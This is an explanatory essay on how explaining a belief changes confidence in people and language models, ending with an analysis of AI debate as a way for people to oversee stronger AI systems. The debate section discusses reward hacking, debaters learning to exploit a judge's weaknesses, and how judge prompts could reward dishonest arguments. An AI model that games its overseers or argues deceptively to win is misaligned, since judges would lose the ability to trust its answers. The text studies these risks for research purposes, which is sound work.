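In all of these experiments, people explained texts that were supposed to be correct. A reader who could explain the text on volcanoes smoothly had probably understood it and would do well on a test of it. Nobody checks a person's existing beliefs for accuracy before she explains them, so a smooth explanation shows that her beliefs fit together, but they may still be wrong.

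In *To what extent can think sheets with or without reflection prompts support …*, Prinz-Weiß and Röhm (2025) describe this problem in statistics. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, but many students think covariance proves that one quantity causes the other. This misconception is coherent enough that a student can keep using it to interpret new data without noticing that her explanations are wrong. In earlier studies by Prinz and colleagues, students with more misconceptions about covariance understood a text about it less well and overestimated their understanding more.

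In the formula, a coherent misconception can make the cue's validity negative. Suppose a person explains her false beliefs better than her true ones, and the validity is −0.3. If she pays little attention to how well her explanations go, with a reliance of 0.3, her accuracy is −0.09. If a prompt raises her reliance to 0.9, her accuracy falls to −0.27, so paying closer attention to how well she can explain her beliefs would make her worse at telling the true ones from the false ones.

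People also tend to take mental effort as a sign that they haven't learned something, although effort is often a poor guide to learning. A person who judges her beliefs by effort would lose more confidence in her true belief about the refrigerator than in her false one about the seasons.

The studies of covariance don't show this process directly. Prinz and colleagues counted misconceptions and measured overconfidence, but they didn't ask students to explain their misconceptions and then record how smooth the explanations felt. Students with more misconceptions could also have been overconfident simply because they got more questions wrong while expecting about the same score as everyone else.

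### What happens when people are told about their mistakes

A refutation text states a misconception, says that it is wrong, and then gives the correct account. According to *Refuting Overconfidence*, such texts prevent misconceptions from harming students' comprehension of statistics and their judgments of their own comprehension. They may help most with misconceptions that people are sure of. Van Loon and colleagues found in 2015 that students corrected more of their high-confidence misconceptions after refutation texts than after ordinary ones, but the type of text made little difference for low-confidence misconceptions.

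Prinz-Weiß and Röhm gave 92 university students a text on covariance and a list of four common misconceptions about it. One group only read this material. A second group used the text to write the correct answer next to each misconception. A third group did the same and also answered questions about whether the text contradicted or confirmed each misconception. All the students then predicted how many of four test questions they would get right.

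| Group | Average score (out of 4) | Predicted score minus actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 2.40 | +0.13 |
| Wrote correct answers | 2.97 | −0.19 |
| Wrote answers and compared them with the misconceptions | 2.87 | −0.10 |

The number of misconceptions fell by a similar amount in all three groups, and neither writing exercise made students' predictions significantly more accurate. In a 2021 study by Prinz and colleagues, a similar exercise had prevented misconceptions from making students overconfident. In Prinz-Weiß and Röhm's study, students who started with more misconceptions were no more overconfident than others even when they only read, so the exercise had little to correct. Prinz-Weiß and Röhm also measured only the difference between predicted and actual totals, which is of little use for measuring discrimination.

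The answers in the third group show that a misconception can survive a direct comparison with the truth. The students had the misconceptions in front of them, along with a text stating that a covariance of zero only rules out a linear relationship between two quantities. Nine of the 30 students nevertheless said that the text confirmed the misconception that zero covariance means no relationship at all, and six said that it confirmed the misconception about causes.

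Among students who only read the material, those who began with fewer misconceptions did worse on the test. Prinz-Weiß and Röhm suggest that reading that the mistakes were common may have made these students doubt what they knew. If so, mentioning a popular falsehood can weaken a true belief, which would be a serious problem for prompts that ask people to consider the other side. But the group had only 30 students, and three earlier studies had found the opposite pattern, so the result could easily be due to chance.

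### Patterns that have exceptions

People can also go wrong by explaining a real pattern. In category-learning experiments, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found in 2013 that prompts to explain made people look for broad patterns. This helps when a pattern holds without exception, but when there were exceptions, people who explained tended to apply the pattern to them too and learned the categories less well.

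Many counterintuitive truths are exceptions to useful patterns. A refrigerator cools the things inside it, but someone who extends this pattern will wrongly conclude that leaving its door open cools the kitchen. Similarly, people who think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun are extending the sound rule that it is warmer closer to a fire.

The experiments measured how well people learned categories, so they don't show that explaining makes people more confident about the exceptions they get wrong. But they weaken the argument that explaining must favour the truth because true beliefs fit more of the evidence, since a pattern that covers eight cases out of ten fits most of the evidence but gives the wrong answer in the other two.

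### Explaining why right answers are right and wrong ones are wrong

If people can explain falsehoods easily, it might help to have them explain why a falsehood is wrong as well as why the truth is right. In work published in 2002, Siegler tried this with children learning to solve arithmetic problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. Children who explained both why correct answers were right and why incorrect answers were wrong learned more than those who explained only correct answers. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson reported a similar advantage in 2012 for children who compared correct and incorrect examples involving decimals.

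A likely reason is that explaining a right answer doesn't remove the appeal of the wrong one. A child can understand why 0.7 is larger than 0.25 and still feel that the longer number should be bigger. Explaining why a longer decimal isn't always larger weakens the case for the wrong answer, which should make her more confident in the right one.

But in both lines of work, the researchers told the children which answers were correct, so the children didn't have to find out by explaining. Students who read refutation texts and those in the covariance experiment had the same help. These studies show that explaining can help people understand and remember a correction, but they don't show that people can correct themselves by explaining.

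When people explain why an answer labelled right or wrong is so, they probably learn which it is mainly from the label. In the firefighter experiments, students readily explained whichever pattern they had read about, whether it favoured risk-takers or cautious men. Many people would probably explain just as readily why a right answer was wrong if a teacher had mislabelled it. An experimenter could test this by having people explain the same pairs of answers with correct labels, with no labels, and with reversed labels. If confidence followed the labels, and people without labels got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the explaining itself would have helped little.

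The quality of explanations also matters, and people often need help producing good ones. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found larger immediate benefits in mathematics when learners had this help. The prompt "explain" on its own provides neither the help nor the correct answer.

People can be given something to check their beliefs against without being told the answer. In a 2024 study by Theobald and colleagues, children made predictions while learning how objects displace water, and some also had to think about how their predictions related to what they had learned. The children who also did this were better at recognising their wrong predictions and revised their misconceptions faster during the lesson, but they did no better on tests afterwards.

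Bascandziev found that adults corrected more of their misconceptions about physics through thought experiments when he prompted them to consider what their answers implied and how these related to their earlier beliefs. Similarly, the woman explaining the seasons can reject her explanation without anyone telling her it is wrong, but only if she already knows that Australians have Christmas in summer and the prompt leads her to think of it.

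## Tests of language models that answer or explain before stating confidence

A language model can answer thousands of questions and rate its confidence in each answer, so researchers can measure AUROC far more precisely with models than with people, who tire after a few explanations. But in most of the model experiments, the model solves a problem before rating its confidence, whereas the human experiments mostly ask people to explain something they already believe or have just read.

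### Where a model's confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it produces "85%" in the same way as the rest of its answer, so nothing guarantees that the number matches its real chance of being right. The number may also reflect how people usually write about confidence, or the wording of the request. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models rated the same answers again under equivalent prompts, between 4.0% and 9.1% of the answers crossed a confidence threshold of 0.8 just because the prompt had changed. A small shift after an explanation prompt could likewise come from the change in wording rather than from the explanation.

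*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two ways a model might produce a confidence rating. It might work out its confidence only when asked, using the question and answer, or it might form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. In the first case, an explanation written between the answer and the confidence rating becomes part of the text the model uses to work out its confidence. In the second, the explanation might not affect the rating.

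Researchers can also read off the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the letter it picks. For other answers, they can ask the model whether a given answer is correct and calculate

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2 has a confidence of 0.75. This measure is called P(True).

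Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but this does not always hold. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that P(True) had a lower calibration error than stated percentages in all six chat models they tested. However, they had the models rate every option, including ones the models would not have chosen.

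A third method uses a probe, a small statistical model that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. A linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are weights fitted to answers that researchers have already marked, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, a paper prepared for a 2027 conference, fitted probes to five open models. After the models had answered, the probes' AUROC was 0.07 to 0.15 higher than that of the stated numbers.

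This suggests that the activations contain information about correctness that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. But a probe learns from answers marked right or wrong, so it may only learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Predictors that Kale derived from the probes did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics, which fits this explanation.

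### Solving, justifying and explaining rival answers

Suppose a researcher asks a model what happens to the temperature of a closed kitchen when someone leaves the refrigerator door open. There are three things the model could do before giving its final rating:

- **Solving:** The model estimates its chance of answering correctly, works out an answer, and rates that answer.
- **Justifying a fixed answer:** The researcher supplies an answer, say that the kitchen warms up, and the model explains how this happens before rating it.
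- **Explaining rival answers:** The model explains how the kitchen could warm up and how it could cool down, then rates the answers.

Asking a model to justify its answer or explain rival answers matches the human experiments, because the model rates the same claim twice with only the explanation in between. Asking it to solve a problem doesn't match them, because the model has no answer yet when it gives its first rating and can only predict how well it will do. A lower rating afterward therefore doesn't show that it has lost confidence in a particular belief, just as a student who expects to pass an exam and comes out sure she has failed hasn't lost confidence in one.

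An earlier method, maieutic prompting (2022), had a model explain why a statement might be true and why it might be false, then searched for the answer most consistent with the explanations. It was meant to improve the model's answers, not to test how explaining affects confidence.

### Confidence before and after solving

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, how likely they were to solve a problem, and told them not to try it yet. The models then answered with step-by-step reasoning. Finally, they saw the question and their answer again and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did this for 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

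| | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual recall | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude, factual recall | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Claude, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

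Both ratings concern the same answers, so the changes in AUROC can't come from the models getting different questions right. Claude's rise in mathematics from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.79 is the only change clearly larger than the margins of error. Factual recall improved little, which makes sense because a model recalling a boxer's name has no long solution to check, as it does in mathematics.

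But Kale limited answers to 450 tokens, or a few hundred words. If the limit cut off some long solutions, Claude could have recognised them as wrong just because they were unfinished, and part of the gain in mathematics would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

On logic, GPT-5.4's calibration error fell sharply, while its AUROC rose by only 0.01. A uniform drop in confidence would have this effect on an overconfident model. Claude's calibration on logic got worse, which Kale takes as a sign that long reasoning can create false certainty.

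Where the models lacked knowledge, their confidence also remained a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. On 201 questions about local events, written by native speakers of Marathi, the AUROC for confidence stated after answering was 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude. Kale also had annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. For answers containing invented facts, the models' average confidence was 0.84 before answering and still 0.76 afterwards.

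Kale's later paper, which used 1,800 questions per domain, reports mostly modest gains. Across the five open models, AUROC rose by an average of about 0.05 for factual recall, 0.04 for logic and 0.03 for mathematics, so the large gain in mathematics seems specific to Claude.

The later paper does not independently confirm the earlier results for the two commercial models. It describes a larger and mostly different collection of questions, yet 22 of its 24 figures for these models match the earlier ones after rounding. One of the two exceptions is Claude's calibration error on logic after answering, which is 0.47 in the earlier paper and 0.27 in the later one. With the earlier figure, Claude's calibration worsens after answering, but with the later figure it improves, so neither is a safe basis for a conclusion.

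*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) shows the clearest selective drop in confidence for wrong answers. When a DeepSeek model could write 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Its average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. However, the reasoning also raised accuracy from 41% to 63%, so the sets of right and wrong answers changed, presumably because the model corrected many of its original errors. The remaining errors may have been on questions where the model visibly struggled, which would lower average confidence in wrong answers even if the model had not changed its mind about any single answer.

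*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than other models, and attributes this to how they adjust their confidence as they reason. Training can also aim directly to make confidence change differently on right and wrong answers. After the training described in *CALIBER* (2026), models' confidence changed more favourably after thinking on questions they got right than on questions they got wrong.

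*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models gave the letter they chose a higher probability when they reasoned before choosing, and that this rise in confidence was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The paper compares this with the finding that people grow more confident in an answer after explaining it.

The disagreement with *Read Your Own Mind* may come from how confidence was measured. Once a model has written an argument for option B, "B" is the likely next token even if the argument is bad, so the token's probability mainly shows that the answer follows from the preceding text. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number at least prompts it to judge the answer.

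### Who gave the answer

Designers of justification experiments have to decide who appears to have given the answer, because this affects the confidence rating even without an explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models multiple-choice questions with one of the four options marked as the answer. They placed that answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence in it. They repeated this for every option.

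The models were more confident in an option when it appeared as their own answer. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages, and 27 for ratings in words from "very low" to "very high". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the difference was 8 to 11 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-5.2, a commercial model.

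The rise had little to do with whether an option was correct. Confidence in right and wrong options overlapped heavily, and models rated some wrong options near zero when they came from the user but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own answers. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's four ratings should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

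When a model justifies its own answer, its confidence might therefore be higher because the answer is its own, not because it explained it. Attributing the answers to the user in every condition would remove much of this problem.

Research on the internal workings of models supports the same conclusion. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces the stated confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to particular internal components, and tests them by replacing the model's wrong answers with other answers, including the right ones. The components set the confidence according to the answer the model was committed to, largely regardless of whether it was true. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states a similar finding in its title.

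### Justifying a fixed answer

Few experiments have matched the human prompt. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which comes closest, people and models rated how plausible an answer was after reading no argument, an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. The arguments swayed both people and models. But GPT-4o had written the arguments, so the raters read explanations instead of producing their own and had no chance to get stuck partway through. A change in plausibility ratings also doesn't show whether the raters got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

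Getting stuck on an explanation may be a weaker signal for models than for people, since a language model can usually produce a fluent paragraph about anything.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models tried to match three short texts about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then learned the answers and explained their guesses. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, with 68 of 114 mentioning stereotyping. It also had the lowest accuracy (23%, compared with 33% expected from guessing) and the highest average confidence (88%) when the models saw the texts without background information. The study used only three texts and collected the explanations after the confidence ratings, so it can't show how explaining affects confidence, but it does show that a model can explain its mistakes fluently and still judge badly.

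Models' explanations can still help predict how they will answer other questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models that answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then tried to predict the first group's answers to similar questions. The predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw a model's explanation of its first answer, though 5% to 15% of explanations misled all the predictors.

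An explanation can reveal something about how a model reaches its answer. But a model that diagnoses heart disease using a bad rule can describe the rule accurately without becoming less confident in the diagnosis.

### Explaining rival answers

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether explaining every option changes a model's confidence in a fixed answer. Some existing prompts include parts of such a test. One in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows the model other candidate answers before it rates its own, but forbids any explanation. Another, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), has the model analyse the options in up to 100 words and give them probabilities that add up to 1, but the model is still choosing its answer as it does this.

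*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) tests a related idea without explanations. The language model Qwen3-8B generated alternatives to its own answer, and researchers measured its confidence in each answer separately. Its total confidence across the answers to a question tended to be higher when its own answer was wrong, apparently because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will rate several answers as likely.

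Dividing the model's confidence in its answer by this total could therefore produce a selective drop. Suppose the model rates its own answer 0.9 on each of two questions, and its ratings add up to 1.2 on the question it gets right and 2.0 on the one it gets wrong. After the division, its confidence is 0.75 in the right answer and 0.45 in the wrong one.

This only works if the model is unsure when it is wrong. According to the paper, a model that is confident in its wrong answers, for example because of misconceptions, should produce similar totals for right and wrong answers. Dividing by the total would then lower confidence in both by about the same amount. If explaining rival answers works by exposing uncertainty, it may also fail on misconceptions, where help recognizing a counterintuitive truth is most needed.

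Repeated answering has the same weakness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* had two models answer trivia questions three more times and used the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model. Agreement was also the weakest of the signals compared, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. There were very few errors, but they fit Koriat's account of how people answer misleading questions.

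TruthfulQA would be an obvious benchmark for testing explanation prompts on misconceptions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used it only to test the effect of varying who gave the answer, so it is still unknown whether explaining lowers a model's confidence in misconceptions more than in counterintuitive truths.

### What model results can say about human judges

Language models are useful for trying out an experiment before running it on people. A model can rate the same claim under every condition in separate sessions, so its earlier ratings can't influence later ones. Fatigue doesn't affect its explanations, even over forty claims, and difficulty explaining one claim can't affect the next unless the researcher puts both in the same session. This would make it easy to test whether "How do you know?" and "How does it work?" have different effects on the same claims.

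The results would still be a poor guide to how people respond. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that asking models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, and describes this as contrary to findings from human psychology. The effect also varied a lot between models, so a result for one model might not hold for another.

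Which truths are counterintuitive may also differ between people and models. The open refrigerator is a well-known physics puzzle, and a model trained on many copies of the solution may rate warming the kitchen as more likely than cooling it. Explaining could then raise the model's confidence in the right answer, because it can retrieve the correct mechanism. A person new to the puzzle would have to start from the feeling of cold air coming out of the refrigerator, which suggests the wrong answer.

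Choosing claims that the model rates as implausible would make for a fairer test of the model, but many of those claims would not mislead people. A researcher who wants to know how people respond would also have to test people, preferably with the same claims and prompts, as *Arguments that Alter Minds* did with ready-made arguments.

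## What a drop in confidence would do to an honest AI debater

In AI debate, two models of roughly equal ability argue for rival answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers can also use it for training, by rewarding whichever debater wins. The hope is that honest debaters will win most often, because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

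Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarise two early attempts at such training. In one, debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. In the other, models got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

One such weakness is that judges start with opinions. On the question about the open refrigerator, the honest debater has to explain where the heat goes, while its opponent only has to remind the judge that cold air comes out of the door. People are often more confident in a popular wrong answer than in an unpopular right one, so the judge may be quite sure of the wrong answer before the debate begins.

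Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the kitchen cools down, which is odds of 4:1 for the false answer. By Bayes' rule,

final odds = starting odds × strength of the arguments

where the strength is the factor by which the whole debate, with both sides included, shifts the odds. If the debate is worth a factor of 3 to the honest side, the odds for the false answer fall from 4:1 to 4:3. The judge still gives that answer a probability of 0.57, so the honest debater loses despite having argued better.

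An explanation prompt before the debate could change the judge's starting odds. Whether this helps the honest debater depends on which answers the judge explains and how she gives her verdict.

### When the judge explains both answers

Suppose the judge has to explain how the kitchen could cool down and also how it could warm up. She gets stuck on both and moves towards even odds, from 4:1 to 2:1 for the false answer. The honest side's arguments still shift the odds by a factor of 3, which now brings them to 2:3. The probability of the false answer is then 0.40, so she picks the true answer. Explaining made her less sure of her first opinion without teaching her anything about refrigerators, so the debate has more influence on her verdict.

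A dishonest debater can benefit in the same way when the truth is the intuitive answer. The table shows this for a weaker and a stronger dishonest argument, again with invented numbers.

| | Starting odds for the truth | Odds after the prompt | Final probability of the truth, no prompt | Final probability, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth sounds wrong, honest side worth 3 | 1:4 | 1:2 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
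| Truth sounds right, dishonest side worth 3 | 4:1 | 2:1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Truth sounds right, dishonest side worth 1.5 | 4:1 | 2:1 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

If the dishonest debater is as persuasive as the honest one was about the refrigerator, the prompt makes the honest debater lose. If the dishonest debater's arguments are worth only 1.5, the honest debater still wins, but by a smaller margin.

A debater arguing against the judge's first opinion wins only if its arguments are worth more than the starting odds. The prompt lowers that requirement from 4 to 2, so it changes the verdict only in debates where the arguments are worth between 2 and 4. Let q be the share of questions on which the truth sounds wrong, h the share of those on which the honest side's arguments fall in that range, and d the share of the other questions on which the dishonest side's do. If every judge starts at 4:1, then

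change in the share of debates the truth wins = q × h − (1 − q) × d

Suppose q is 0.2, h is 0.5 and d is 0.1. In a hundred debates, the prompt adds 10 wins for the honest debater and removes 8, a net gain of 2. If only one truth in ten sounds wrong, so that q is 0.1, it adds 5 and removes 9, a net loss of 4. The net effect depends on how common counterintuitive truths are and on how much more persuasive honest arguments are than dishonest ones. False claims usually sound less plausible than true ones, so q is probably well below one half for ordinary questions. It may be higher for the difficult questions that debate is meant for, but nobody knows by how much.

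On the refrigerator question, training without the prompt would reward the model that argued for cooling, while training with it would reward the model that argued for warming. More generally, the prompt makes it easier to win with an unpopular answer, so training rewards a model less for agreeing with the judge and more for arguing well. That encourages honesty only if true answers are easier to argue for than false ones.

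Developers could instead set each debater's reward to the judge's final probability for its answer, but the problem would remain. In the last row of the table, the honest debater wins with or without the prompt, but the prompt lowers its reward from 0.73 to 0.57. The prompt would weaken the incentive to be honest without changing the verdict.

### When each claim has to clear a fixed line

A judge could also check an argument one claim at a time, accept only claims she rates above a fixed confidence threshold, and reject the whole argument if any claim fails. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and explaining lowers her confidence in every claim by 0.1.

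| Claim | Made by | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refrigerator removes heat from the air inside it | Honest debater | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| It releases that heat at the coils | Honest debater | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Its motor adds more heat | Honest debater | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Cold air comes out of the open door | Dishonest debater | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Cold air cools the air it mixes with | Dishonest debater | 0.95 | 0.85 |

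Before the drop, both arguments pass. Afterwards the honest one fails because of the claim about the coils, while the dishonest one still passes. Both of the dishonest debater's claims are true, but they mislead the judge because they leave out the heat released at the back.

If a judge accepts only claims it rates above a threshold, a uniform drop in confidence makes it reject those that were just above the threshold, whether they are true or false. These are likely to include counterintuitive truths, and an honest argument for a surprising answer usually depends on at least one. If the judge instead rated the two answers separately and picked the higher-rated one, lowering both ratings by 0.1 would not change the winner.

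Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would offset the drop in confidence in this example, but people respond to explaining so differently that no single adjustment would suit every judge.

If developers reward a debater only when its argument passes, they teach it to avoid claims near the line. It could do this with short arguments built from things the judge already believes. An honest debater might learn to leave out the coils, even though its argument would then no longer explain why the room warms up. A debater free to choose its answer would have a reason to avoid counterintuitive truths altogether. The drop in confidence strengthens this incentive by putting more true claims below the line.

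### When the judge explains only the honest debater's claim

Suppose the judge only has to explain how the kitchen could warm up. She gets stuck, and her odds for the truth fall from 1:4 to 1:8. If the honest debater's arguments multiply her odds by 3, she ends at 3:8 instead of 3:4, which lowers her final probability for the truth from 0.43 to 0.27. To win, the honest debater now needs arguments that multiply her odds by more than 8, rather than more than 4.

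A designer could cause this by accident. When one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, asking the judge to explain the proposal would seem natural. The designer might also ask the judge to explain whichever answer she finds less plausible, to give it a fair hearing. Whenever the truth is counterintuitive, she would then be explaining the true answer.

If the judge got stuck explaining the false answer instead, her odds for the truth might rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and the truth would win with probability 0.60. But the designer can't test only the false answer, because the debate is meant to find out which answer is false. Tossing a coin to choose which answer to test would favour neither side on average, but the result of a close debate would then depend on the toss.

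This arrangement gives debaters the clearest incentive to be dishonest. The judge explains before the debate starts, so the honest debater can't help her with the explanation. Its only options are to argue more than twice as strongly as it needs to here, or to defend an answer she already finds easy to explain. Training would reward a model for choosing the easy answer whenever it could.

All of this assumes that the judge gets stuck, but someone who could explain how the kitchen warms up would be unlikely to start with odds of 4:1 against the truth.

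### What people do after failing to explain

The discussion so far has assumed that the arguments are equally strong with and without the prompt. But failing to explain something might change how readily a judge accepts what others tell her. Two sets of experiments on this question suggest different answers.

In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to rate their agreement with an economic statement, such as "Trade with China makes most Americans better off", from 1 to 5. Participants then saw how 100 people had answered and rated the statement again. Everyone saw the same answers, but some participants read that they came from economists and others that they came from the public. In most of the experiments, participants had first tried to explain something.

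| What participants did first | Shift towards economists | Shift towards the public |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (trade question): nothing | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Experiment 2: explained the effects of trade | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Experiment 3: explained recycling | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Experiment 4: explained a helicopter | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Experiment 5: explained the economic issue | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Experiment 5: copied a text | 0.28 | 0.16 |

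In the second, third and fourth experiments, people moved significantly further towards economists' opinions than towards the public's, even after explaining something unrelated. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing to explain something makes people feel ignorant in general, so they give more weight to experts.

The evidence that explaining makes people defer more to experts is weak. Only the fifth experiment randomly assigned people to explain or to copy a text, which makes it a better guide than the pooled results, and the difference was not significant. Meyers and colleagues found a significant effect when they pooled all five experiments, but about half of the pooled control group came from the first experiment, which used different recruits and only two of the five economic issues. When they pooled only the last two experiments, which used the same issues, the effect was not significant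 (p = 0.52).

Across all five experiments combined, people who had written something moved 0.30 towards economists and 0.12 towards the public, while the control group moved 0.20 and 0.21. The total movement was almost the same in both groups, so if the effect is real, explaining may have changed whom people listened to without making them easier to persuade overall.

That would be of limited use to an honest debater. An economist has a recognised claim to know more than the public, but two debaters are often copies of the same model. A judge who decided to trust experts would still have to work out which debater was telling the truth, and both could claim that experts agreed with them.

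In *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, Humiston (2023) had participants read a persuasive argument about a policy, which is closer to debate than reading a count of opinions. Some participants first tried to explain the policy in detail. Humiston expected the argument to change their positions more than those of the other participants, but it changed them less.

People may defend a position more firmly after finding that they can't explain it, or they may become committed to whatever they managed to write. Humiston's result is consistent with both. It is also a single result about policies, where a person can resist an argument without being wrong.

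If judges respond to debates in the same way, a prompt could bring their starting odds closer to even but also weaken the effect of the arguments. Suppose explaining both answers halves the odds for the false answer from 4:1 to 2:1, and halves the factor by which the honest arguments shift those odds from 3 to 1.5. The final odds are then 2:1.5, or 4:3, the same as without the prompt, so the false answer keeps its probability of 0.57. The prompt would also make no difference for an equally persuasive dishonest debater arguing against an intuitive truth.

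### Explanations a judge writes and explanations she reads

An explanation prompt makes the judge write her own explanation, and as she writes she may find that she doesn't know what happens at the coils. In a debate, she reads an explanation in which the debater has already filled in that step, correctly or not.

Reading an explanation usually makes people more confident in the claim it explains. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, found that an explanation made more difference when the source was unreliable than when it was reliable, presumably because people tend to believe a reliable source without one. Explaining a claim also affected how reliable people thought the source was. A judge who knows that one of the two debaters is defending a false answer has reason to distrust both, so their explanations may have an especially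 large effect on her.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations help people decide correctly. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also read its explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants followed the model's predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no kind of explanation made their answers significantly more accurate.

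In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the model was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. These results concern a single adviser, whereas debate is meant to give a second model the chance to object.

Debate researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. In a study by Carro and colleagues, the average confidence of the 80 people who judged consultancies rose from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Among the 92 people in the comparable debate condition, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy improved. One-sided explanations can make judges much more confident without making them more accurate.

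The difference between reading and writing affects when the judge should explain. Before the debate, she can only use what she already knows, so she is likely to fail to explain a counterintuitive truth. Afterwards, she can use what the honest debater has told her. If she can then describe how the heat reaches the coils, that is some evidence that she has understood the argument. But she could just be repeating a debater's words, as readers can when they summarise a text straight after reading it. A delay or a new question about the same mechanism would test her understanding better.

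### Debates in which the judge starts out wrong

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that the prior beliefs of language-model judges strongly affected their verdicts, and recommended measuring judges' beliefs before a debate. Two experiments with human judges have done this.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after questioning two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds. Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups improved by about seven percentage points. Consultancy did not help overall; accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

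Debate corrected mistaken judges more often when they had been less sure of themselves.

| Confidence before the debate | Wrong judges who switched to the truth | Right judges who switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 61.5% | 11.8% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 20.2% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 33.3% | 13.1% |

Unsure judges were easier to correct than very confident ones but apparently no easier to mislead, which is what designers would want from a prompt that lowers confidence. This doesn't show that such a prompt would have the same effect, because these judges were unsure for their own reasons. Perhaps they knew how little they knew about a particular claim, and a prompt could make them unsure for worse reasons. The figures for low confidence could also come from as few as 30 debates, with 8 of 13 wrong judges corrected and 2 of 17 right ones misled.

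True answers seem to have been easier to argue for in the same experiment's consultancies. Judges who started out wrong switched in 75% of 83 sessions with a consultant defending the truth, while judges who started out right switched in 51% of 140 sessions with a consultant defending a falsehood. If debates on other subjects have a similar gap, a prompt that moves judges towards even odds is more likely to help, although 51% is still a high success rate for false answers.

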